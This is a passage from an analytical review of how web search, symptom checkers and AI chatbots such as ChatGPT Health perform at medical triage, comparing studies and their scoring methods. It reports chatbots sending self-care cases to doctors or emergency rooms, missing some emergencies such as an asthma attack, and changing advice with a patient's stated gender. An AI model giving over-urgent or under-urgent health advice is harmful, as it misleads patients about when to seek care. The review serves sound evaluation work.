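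White and Horvitz also examined the search records of people who had agreed to share them. Of 11,158 sessions that included a common symptom, 5.3% escalated, for example from "headache" to "brain tumor treatment", and 7.4% moved on to a harmless explanation. Their software missed many cases, so they checked 250 of the remaining sessions by hand and raised the estimates to roughly 33% for escalation and 25% for harmless explanations. The 33% is a loose estimate because it includes sessions in which the person searched for the illness before the symptom. Researchers also can't tell from search records whether someone was frightened, curious or ill.

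In a follow-up, *Predicting Escalations of Medical Queries Based on Web Page Structure and Content*, White and Horvitz (2010) built programs that used the pages people visited to predict whether their searches would escalate next. But the later studies that asked people about their anxiety found no average increase from searching. Levine and Mehrotra suggest this may be because search engines had improved by then, and note that several had added health information from major medical centers.

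The two sets of findings may be compatible. In the 2009 records, 700 people moved toward either a serious or a harmless explanation, and only 21 of them did both at different times, which suggests that some people are more prone to escalate than others. Average anxiety could stay the same while a minority become more worried and others feel reassured. Neither anxiety study closely matched the situation of someone alone at home with a symptom. Levine and Mehrotra's participants imagined a sick relative, and Martin and colleagues took their second anxiety reading after the patient had seen a clinician.

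### When the search page answers by itself

All of this research is about search pages made up mainly of links. In 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, which puts summaries written by a language model above the links. According to BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025), such summaries cut visits to websites by 40% to 60%, so many people now read one answer where they might once have compared several.

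In January 2026 the Guardian published examples of Google's AI Overviews that health experts considered dangerous. One advised pancreatic cancer patients to avoid fatty food, according to the Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026). Specialists cited in Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) called this the reverse of the usual guidance and warned that it could make patients more likely to die. Another Overview gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that people could wrongly read their own results as healthy.

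Google disputed the findings, saying that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that Overviews link to reputable sources and are broadly accurate, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. But within about ten days it had removed the summaries for two questions about normal liver test results. According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026), a spokesperson told the Guardian that Google does not comment on individual removals and works on broad improvements. Removing the summary for one exact wording is a narrow fix, because people can ask the same question in many ways.

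Google also says that Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. In a later Guardian article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory accuses the company of playing down warnings that the medical advice may be wrong.

These examples show that serious errors happen but not how often, and the cancer and liver cases concern diet and test results, not the cause of a symptom. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries aren't backed...*, reports on a broader analysis in which one claim in nine lacked support. That analysis was not limited to health, and a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. The harm is even harder to count because, as Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside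 the platform and the user has no way to report it.

A small Australian experiment compared AI-assisted search with ordinary search, but it tested navigating the health system rather than diagnosis. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland to use either Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web and writes an answer, or Google. The eight tasks included finding a nearby mental health center and working out who qualifies for a travel allowance.

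Copilot users averaged 68.2% accuracy and Google users 65.9%. Copilot users did clearly better on two of the eight tasks. For example, 84% of them named the right service for applying for aged care, compared with 58% of Google users. The other six tasks showed no clear difference, though Google users were somewhat more likely to find the correct phone number for the allowance.

The scoring may have favored Copilot. Simmich and colleagues gave points for correct information and took none away for errors, which rewards long answers. The typical Copilot user's answer was more than twice as long as the typical Google user's. But participants used a free version of Copilot from late 2024, and the paid AI search tools that the researchers tried beforehand were substantially more accurate.

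## Do chatbots beat symptom checkers on the same written cases?

In late 2023, researchers in Berlin entered posts from Reddit into 12 symptom checkers and five chatbots for *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, the study that also tested laypeople on those posts.

### Cases from people who were still deciding

The Harvard vignettes came from textbooks and other medical sources, so their writers already had a diagnosis in mind. One vignette, about a swollen eye, includes physical exam findings. A person at home doesn't have those findings and may not know which details matter.

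The Berlin team wanted cases from people who had symptoms and had not yet decided what to do, so they collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. They drew posts at random until they had 45 with the mix of symptoms that people usually enter into a symptom checker. They excluded posts that made no sense without a photo, contained laboratory values, or came from people who had already seen a professional about the problem. In one of the 45, described in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026), someone lying down at night had pain near the chest that got worse with breathing. The pain went away after a few minutes, and the person wanted to know whether to seek care anyway.

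Two doctors classed two of the cases as emergencies, 30 as needing a doctor less urgently and 13 as suitable for self-care, whereas the Harvard set has 15 of each. The small number of emergencies is probably realistic, since someone with crushing chest pain is more likely to call an ambulance than to write a post. But about 80% of the posts the team reviewed failed its criteria, so the cases represent a fairly narrow group of posts.

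| Triage accuracy | Laypeople | 12 symptom checkers | 5 chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies (2 cases) | 78.6% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Non-emergencies (30 cases) | 73.2% | 76.4% | 95.3% |
| Self-care (13 cases) | 34.6% | 46.8% | 6.2% |
| All 45 Reddit cases | 62.4% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| All 45 Harvard cases | 60.9% | 48.9% | 57.8% |

The symptom checkers and the chatbots both scored about 68% on the Reddit cases, a few percentage points higher than laypeople. A program that told every user to see a doctor within the week would have done almost as well, scoring 66.7%, because that was the right advice in 30 of the 45 cases.

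The chatbots came close to doing that. They were right about nearly all the non-emergencies, but only four of their 65 answers on the self-care cases were correct. Kopka and Feufel (2024) report in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* that all five chatbots failed to solve the same nine cases, whereas each case was solved by at least one layperson and at least one symptom checker. The chatbots' 50% accuracy on emergencies is unreliable because it is based on only ten answers.

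The scoring favored the checkers, because two students entered each case separately and a checker got credit if either student got the right answer, while each chatbot had only one attempt. The checkers' results also varied with who entered the cases. For one student, 52.5% of the checkers' errors were too urgent, compared with 74.0% for the other.

The chatbots did better on the Reddit cases than on the Harvard ones, but only because the mix of cases was different. If the Reddit set had contained 15 cases at each level and the chatbots' accuracy at each level had stayed the same, they would have averaged about 50%. By the same calculation, the checkers would have averaged 66%, so the mix doesn't fully explain their improvement. The generous scoring may explain part of it, and so may three years of software updates, since the checkers' Harvard scores date from 2020.

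The checkers' ranking also changed. On a score that adjusts for the difficulty of the cases each one answered, Drugs.com fell from first place to seventh and Ada from second to sixth. NHS 111 online, the British health service's checker, rose from eighth to joint first.

### The 2025 systematic review

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviews 19 studies, including the Berlin study, selected from 1,549 screened. It covers only triage, because Kopka and colleagues consider a diagnosis of little use to a layperson.

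| Triage accuracy | Symptom checkers | Chatbots | Laypeople |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall, lowest to highest | 11.5% to 90.0% | 57.8% to 76.0% | 47.3% to 62.4% |
| Emergencies, average | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergencies, average | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care, average | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The pattern by urgency is the same as in Berlin. The ranges in the first row are harder to compare. Those for checkers and chatbots run from the worst product to the best, but the range for laypeople runs from the lowest study average to the highest, so it doesn't show how much individuals differ.

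The chatbots' narrow range is also weaker evidence of consistency than it appears. It comes from five studies, mostly of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 families, and three used the Harvard vignettes or cases based on them. Those vignettes had been public since 2015, so the models may have been trained on them and their answers. Patients did not enter their own symptoms in any of the five studies.

Laypeople's scores also depend on the scoring rules. Their lowest score on emergencies, 57.5%, comes from an experiment by Levine and Mehrotra, whose own, more lenient rules gave the same people 87.0%. Kopka and colleagues found a high or unclear risk of bias in 17 of the 19 studies, most often because the researchers used invented, clear-cut cases.

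### Newer ChatGPT models on the Berlin cases

All of the chatbots in the review are now obsolete. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) therefore ran 22 OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2, on the 45 Reddit cases, ten times each. They found no steady improvement from older to newer models. The best model, o1-mini, gave the right advice 74% of the time and the worst, gpt-4.1-nano, 44%.

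GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, one of the newest models tested, was wrong in 217 of 450 answers, and 216 of those errors were too urgent. Its accuracy was about 52%, well below the 66.7% that a program would score by always recommending an appointment. Only 130 of its answers concerned self-care cases, so at least 86 of the 216 overly urgent answers must have sent non-emergencies to emergency care.

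The models did better on emergencies. Every model except GPT-5 recognized both emergencies in all ten runs, and GPT-5 recognized them in 35 of 40 answers across its two modes. But two cases are far too few to show that a tool is safe.

The best model on self-care cases, o4-mini-high, got 48% of them right. This rose to 77% when the researchers ran it ten times per case and kept the least urgent answer. But this method can also miss more emergencies, and the test set had only two, too few to measure that risk.

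Better instructions made the models somewhat more accurate. In the other 2026 experiment on these cases, Kopka and Feufel told ten models to compare each case with typical ones and to imagine how the usual decision would turn out. Accuracy on self-care cases rose from 13.4% to 29.8%, and overall accuracy from 63.3% to 67.6%. Few people would write such a prompt themselves, but a company could build it into its product.

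### Tests of emergencies in 2026

The Berlin set has too few emergencies to show how often chatbots miss them. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 invented psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In these responses, they often noted that the person was getting much worse but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait.

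The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. When the right answer was an assessment within a week, the models chose it only 19.6% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Some of these cases were hard for clinicians too, since pairs of them agreed on the urgency only 63% of the time.

Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The models ranked the cases similarly by urgency but set different thresholds between levels. Weilnhammer's team found that they could raise each model's accuracy by relabeling its answers, without missing more emergencies. Symptom checkers' thresholds shifted in a similar way between 2015 and 2020.

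The test's main limit is that another model wrote the users' messages, which included every relevant fact and were typically more than 500 words long. People in a crisis rarely write such long, complete messages. Weilnhammer and colleagues contrast their result with a test in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged about half of the emergencies. Three of the researchers, including the first author, work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.

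A Japanese test, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026), produced a far worse result with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The test combined six urgent scenarios with various invented patient profiles. The model recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 99.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the settings. For a sudden severe headache that worsened with movement, its most common recommendation was self-care.

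The model's uniform failure on emergencies in Japanese looks more like a result of the prompts than of missing medical knowledge, so it doesn't show that chatbots miss every such emergency. The prompts told the model to behave as a layperson, not a clinician, and to avoid treatment advice, so its answers may reflect what it expects an ordinary person to do. Harada also took the acceptable answers from the literature on Japanese emergency care, without having clinicians judge the individual cases.

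In the Japanese test, the model often said to act immediately while recommending an action that was not urgent enough. Chatbots also give mixed advice in ordinary use, and an audit that records a single triage level can't capture it. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT answered a vague question about dizziness with self-care advice, a list of reasons to get urgent care and a request for more information. Symptom checkers usually end with one recommendation, so scoring both tools on a single label tests the checker's real output but an artificial version of the chatbot's.

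### Same symptoms, different patient

Chatbots also take account of who the patient is, and it isn't always clear that they should. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots in the field of view. Only the stated age and gender changed, and one version gave no gender. Each model answered each version 30 times, for 630 answers. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency room.

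| Stated patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

According to Wong, the gap arises because the models give young women a different diagnosis, idiopathic intracranial hypertension. This is raised pressure around the brain with no known cause, and it mostly affects women of childbearing age. Doctors usually manage it outside the hospital, so a model that gives this diagnosis may recommend an appointment. For men, the models were more likely to mention a possible tumor or other mass, which makes an emergency visit seem more reasonable. The gap disappears at 65, when idiopathic intracranial hypertension is much rarer.

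The results fit this explanation only partly. Gemini named the condition for all the 25-year-old women, but also for 77% of the 25-year-old men. It mentioned a possible mass for 87% of the women, yet recommended the emergency room for none of them. Claude named the condition for every 25-year-old, male or female. The models seem to have reweighted the possible diagnoses more than they replaced one with another.

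A model can reasonably consider a condition more likely in the people who usually get it, as a symptom checker that starts from base rates does. But judging urgency by the most likely diagnosis alone is an error. This condition can cause permanent loss of sight, and the less likely explanations are dangerous too. Babylon's program was designed to avoid this error by weighing the harm each condition could do.

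Wong argues that the symptoms justify an emergency visit for anyone. If so, the three models under-triaged 25-year-old women in 93% to 100% of trials. But no clinician set a reference answer, and some of the "doctor appointment" answers called for prompt or urgent assessment. The experiment shows that stated gender can change the advice a great deal, but it covers only one set of symptoms, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

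### Why the average checker is a poor yardstick

Whether chatbots beat symptom checkers depends heavily on the checker. Symptomate scored 11.5%, the bottom of the review's range, in Gilbert's comparison of eight apps, but 77.8% in another study. In Gilbert's comparison, 97.8% of Symptomate's triage advice still counted as "safe". That comparison used six triage levels while some others used two, so the range partly reflects differences in scoring, but much of it reflects real differences between checkers. Because the products differ so much, an average across them doesn't describe the one a user chooses.

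A good symptom checker can do about as well as a chatbot. NHS 111 online averaged 66.1% across the studies in the review and GPT-4 averaged 71.3%, though not on the same cases. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (2025) compared NHS 111 online with ChatGPT and Gemini on the same small set of vignettes, and each tool made one mistake. NHS 111 online missed one of five emergencies, recommending a call with a nurse for a sudden form of glaucoma that can cause blindness. Both chatbots recognized all five emergencies but rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was.

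Chatbots most clearly beat symptom checkers at recognizing that a problem needs a doctor. Given a full description, recent models also catch most emergencies, although the psychiatric test suggests they still miss about one in 20. They are much worse at recognizing when someone can stay at home. On the Berlin cases, the best of the 22 OpenAI models got 48% of the self-care cases right, about the same as the average symptom checker in 2023. Someone deciding whether to seek care at all may therefore do better with a good symptom checker.

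## Does ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

The claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies comes from one test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The testing began on January 9, 2026, two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Its advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, or 52%. But those answers covered only two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 errors were about one of them, asthma.

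### The Mount Sinai test

The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and lab results. The researchers then varied four details, each with two options: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something like a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. Testing all 16 combinations on each of the 60 versions produced 960 answers.

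In every prompt, the researchers told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. Three physicians on the team set the reference answers from medical guidelines. They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighboring levels for the other half, which were borderline cases. The table covers the vignettes with only one accepted level.

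| Reference answer | Vignettes | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency room now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

News reports correctly give either 35% or 65% for the patients who could stay at home, depending on whether they count right or wrong answers. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), ChatGPT Health sent none of the non-urgent patients to the emergency room and instead recommended steps such as making an appointment. It did recommend needless emergency visits in 35 of 160 answers for patients who should have seen a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* reported instead that it sent 64% of people who didn't need immediate care to the emergency room.

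For patients who could stay at home, ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 34% of answers when it had measurements and in 95% when it had only symptoms and history, which is all that most people at home can offer. Other chatbots did about as badly on self-care cases in the Berlin tests. The ChatGPT Health figures come from only four scenarios, and some answers scored as errors don't look like mistakes. One scenario was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and the team listed the diagnosis as hemorrhoids "vs colorectal concern". ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 answers, and many doctors would probably agree.

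The prompt also asked for a confidence rating, but this was of little use because it averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones. In the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, confidence was also high for all 23 answers that under-triaged an emergency.

### Where the 52% comes from

The emergency room was the only right answer in just four vignettes. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 28 of 32 answers about the asthma attack (88%) and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis (16%). The 52% figure is the average of these two rates and a poor estimate of either.

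The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with measurements, blood oxygen was somewhat low, carbon dioxide was slightly raised, and peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, was 320 against a personal best of 520. The researchers, citing asthma guidelines, treat this combination as a warning that the patient's breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health often flagged a problem. In one answer it described the attack as "unstable" but also mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and it recommended care "within 24 to 48 hours".

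ChatGPT Health made all five of its errors on ketoacidosis when the case included lab results. When it had only the symptoms, it sent the patient to the emergency room every time. With the results, it sometimes described the ketoacidosis as early or mild and recommended waiting for an appointment, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

Ramaswamy and colleagues call their error rates a likely lower bound, because the vignettes were complete and well organized and real users' messages often aren't. But their results don't support the idea that less complete messages would lead to more missed emergencies. Although adding measurements to the vignettes raised accuracy from 55% to 78% across all the cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly more of the emergencies with measurements (56%) than without them (47%). Chance could explain a gap of that size.

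After the journal's reviewers noted how few emergencies the study included, the team tested four textbook ones, which were a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the share of under-triaged emergencies from 52% to 17%. The team ran the extra cases on January 27, and OpenAI may have changed the product by then. Both percentages depend on which illnesses the researchers picked, so neither is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real life.

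The 52% also leaves out 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and a suspected blood clot in the leg, in which the physicians accepted advice either to go to the emergency room or to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer 99.5% of the time in these scenarios. That figure depends on the physicians' judgment that waiting a day with possible appendicitis is acceptable, and a stricter panel could have counted some of those answers as missed emergencies.

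Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that the tool struggled when there was an "element of time". On this view, it recognizes emergencies that are obvious from the start but not those where the danger lies in how the illness is developing. The asthma answers fit this explanation well, but the ketoacidosis answers fit it less well because 27 of 32 were right.

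One reviewer also objected, and the researchers agreed, that the 960 answers made the test look larger than it was, because changing the patient's race or insurance rarely changed the advice. The 64 emergency answers came from just four questions, each asked 16 times with small changes.

### When a friend says it is nothing

In half of the prompts, someone close to the patient played down the symptoms. Among urgent cases with a single right answer, the under-triage rate was 13.4% with such a comment and 17.9% without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

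The effect appeared in the borderline cases. There, the recommendation differed from ChatGPT Health's baseline answer in 8 of 240 answers without the comment (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with it (13.3%). The researchers report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and Futurism wrote that the tool was "almost 12 times more likely" to downplay symptoms. But an odds ratio does not compare how often something happens. It compares odds, the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it didn't. From the raw counts it is

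$$\frac{32/208}{8/232} \approx 4.5$$

The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within each vignette. This estimate is larger when the advice shifts much more easily for some vignettes than for others. The advice changed four times as often.

The changes also didn't all go in the direction the friend suggested. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care. Only eight of the 40 came from prompts without the friend's comment, so at least 11 of the 32 shifts that followed a dismissive remark were toward *more* urgent care. Only three of the 480 borderline answers recommended less urgent care than either of the two accepted levels. A friend's remark can make the advice less stable, but this test doesn't show that it makes ChatGPT Health miss emergencies.

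The patient's race and gender had no clear effect either, but errors were too rare to rule out an effect. Wong found a large gender gap in other models on a single set of symptoms.

### The suicide-crisis messages

When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. The researchers tested this with seven scenarios, each in two versions, one with measurements and one without. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers, and ten of the 14 versions never triggered it. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained no lab results and in none of the 16 when it included normal lab results, although the patient's risk was the same.

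In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni says the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", appearing more reliably for people at lower risk. The data support this only weakly. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) when the patient had a method in mind and in 23 of 96 (24%) when the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method. Each of those counts comes entirely from one scenario. The banner appeared in 2 of 32 answers (6%) for passive thoughts, the least severe category. The researchers told the journal's reviewers that they found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

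An unpredictable safety banner is a serious fault, whether or not it is inverted. But the written advice is separate from the banner, and it was better. In the mental health vignettes with a single right answer, only one of 64 recommendations was not urgent enough.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, while the test allowed only one message and one answer. OpenAI also told Gizmodo (*ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds*, 2026) that the product was still available only to a limited number of people, with a waiting list. Mount Sinai said about 40 million people were using ChatGPT Health every day,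 but it appears to have confused the product with ChatGPT as a whole.

One of the journal's reviewers had already raised much the same objection. The reviewer wrote that the prompts didn't resemble what a real patient would type and suggested letting the tool answer freely. The researchers replied that a fixed format made the answers easy to score consistently. They added the objection to the paper's limitations but did not try any other prompt.

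### The same cases in a different format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did try other prompts, in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The team, mostly at Macquarie University in Sydney, ran the 60 vignettes in their basic form, with no dismissive friend and no obstacle to care, twice on each of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

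The models first received the original prompt. They then received the same facts rewritten as a patient might write them, and could answer in free text. Finally, they received the rewritten message with an instruction to reply with one letter. A doctor checked that the rewrites kept the facts and the urgency, and the team replaced eight that didn't. Two language models converted the free-text answers to letters.

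Across all 60 vignettes, accuracy varied little by format, at 81.8% for the original prompt, 78.7% for free text and 84.4% for the single letter. But the format made a large difference on the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many answers recommended going to the emergency room now, with both counts where the two judging models disagreed.

| | ChatGPT Health, original test | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free text | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
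| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| **Under-triaged** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

The ketoacidosis case without measurements shows how this happens. A young man with type 1 diabetes writes that he is very thirsty, keeps urinating and feels a bit sick. In free text, the models' answer was that this looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or he couldn't check them.

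Judging models then convert that answer to one of four letters. "Today" falls between C ("within 24 to 48 hours") and D ("now"). The judging models had instructions to score the main recommendation, which was to be seen today, and ignore the conditions attached to it, so they often chose C. The reference answer is D, so the case counts as a missed emergency. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D all 12 times.

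Either the man's readings are high or he can't take them, and the written advice correctly sends him to the emergency room in both cases. The danger is that he remembers only "today", skips the test and waits until the evening. A four-letter score doesn't measure how likely that is, and it would be the same if the answer had simply told him to book an appointment for tomorrow.

Every free-text answer counted as a missed emergency advised same-day care, which was scored as C. In their experiment with internet searches, Levine and Mehrotra treated "immediately" and "the same day" as one level. Under that rule, none of these answers would have counted as an error.

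### What the replication leaves unexplained

The original 52% and the six models' 50% match by coincidence. The format produced the 50% without making the models any less capable, but that doesn't show it also produced the 52%. About a third of the models' free-text misses were on the ketoacidosis case without measurements, which ChatGPT Health got right every time. ChatGPT Health also selected a letter itself, rather than having its prose converted into one, and it chose C even though "go to the ER now" was one of the options.

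The asthma case with measurements is the clearest evidence of a real weakness in ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, all six models in the replication sent this patient to the emergency room every time, while ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 answers. ChatGPT Health also chose C on the basic version, which the six models saw, so the added details about the patient can't explain the difference. The underlying model may explain it, since ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, according to the Mount Sinai team's log, and that model is smaller than most of those in the replication.

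The asthma case without measurements is harder to judge. The Mount Sinai team created it by removing the oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak flow readings but kept the same reference answer. The patient has wheezed for half a day, has had some relief from an inhaler and can talk normally. The models mostly advised being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency room. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers for the replication did not think D was the only defensible answer for asthma. The three Mount Sinai physicians had agreed closely on their ratings (kappa 0.90), but all three used guidelines that one of them had compiled.

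Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia, and that they used only the basic version of each vignette. On the basic versions of the four emergencies, ChatGPT Health had missed one, not half. But this result makes ChatGPT Health look more accurate than it was, because the basic version of the symptoms-only asthma case was the only one of that case's 16 versions in which it recommended the emergency room.

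The models also gave their letter choices and free-text answers in separate responses. A model that wrote "today" in one and picked D in the other may have given different advice each time, so the experiment can't fully separate changes in advice from changes in scoring. Only one doctor reviewed the answers, and checked just 24 of them.

The team has also withdrawn part of its earlier claim. In the title of the paper's first version, it attributed triage failure to format, "not model capability". That claim was based on 17 cases written with the help of language models, on which the tested models were 6.4 points more accurate when they received ordinary patient messages and answered freely. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 picked the emergency letter in 4 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. On the Mount Sinai vignettes, however, free-text answers scored lower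 than letter answers. Forcing a model to choose a letter can hide good advice in some cases and produce it in others, so there is no simple way to correct the 52%.

Neither study tested a conversation, which is what OpenAI says the product is for. A conversation might well help, since 37% of the models' free-text answers included a question for the patient and 60% made going to the emergency room depend on information the model didn't have. But it helps only if the user answers the question or finds the missing information. Measuring how often that happens would require tests with scripted answers or real users.

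*CARE-Bench*, from August 2026, still cites the 52% figure as evidence that a current health tool gives poorly calibrated advice, but the product had changed by then. In July, OpenAI had announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026). Mount Sinai says its researchers plan to test updated versions.

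## Do people make better medical decisions with a chatbot?

People did not make better decisions with a chatbot in the main published trial, which Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 UK adults. Those who used a chatbot chose the right triage level about as often as those who used whatever they normally would at home, and they named a relevant condition less often. Participants decided what to type, read the replies and made the final decision themselves, whereas researchers wrote every message in the ChatGPT Health tests.

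### How the Oxford trial worked

The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold and hay fever to a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of stroke that involves bleeding into the space around the brain. Each described the person's symptoms, daily life and medical history. The researchers included more detail than necessary so that participants would have to work out what mattered. In the hemorrhage scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old engineering student who gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night.

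For each scenario, participants chose one of five triage levels (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance) and named all the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list, the same rule used for the models.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups and collected 600 answers from each group, with at most two scenarios per person. Three groups used a chatbot without knowing which model it ran on. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, chosen because it was widely used; Meta's Llama 3, which other developers can build on; and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use any source. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service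 (NHS) site.

### What the groups got right

The table compares each model's performance alone with its users' final answers. Bean and colleagues give a single upper limit for users in all three chatbot groups. The control group's figures come from *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a German news report on the trial by heise.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
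| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| Model alone picks the right triage level | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participant picks the right triage level | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

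In the control group, 47% of people named a relevant condition, compared with about a third of the chatbot users. That is roughly 1.4 times as often, though the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). They were also more likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions on the doctors' list.

None of the chatbot groups differed clearly from the control group on triage. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of three or four points. It would have detected a benefit of 22 points, which is roughly how far GPT-4o alone was ahead of the control group.

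All four groups tended to under-triage, meaning they chose less urgent care than the case required. This is a little surprising, because chatbots mostly make the opposite mistake when researchers enter the cases. GPT-4o's users leaned slightly toward more urgent care than the control group. If one answer is picked at random from each of these two groups, the GPT-4o user's is more urgent 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Bean and colleagues do not treat this difference as statistically significant, because they made three such comparisons and chance could produce a difference of that size.

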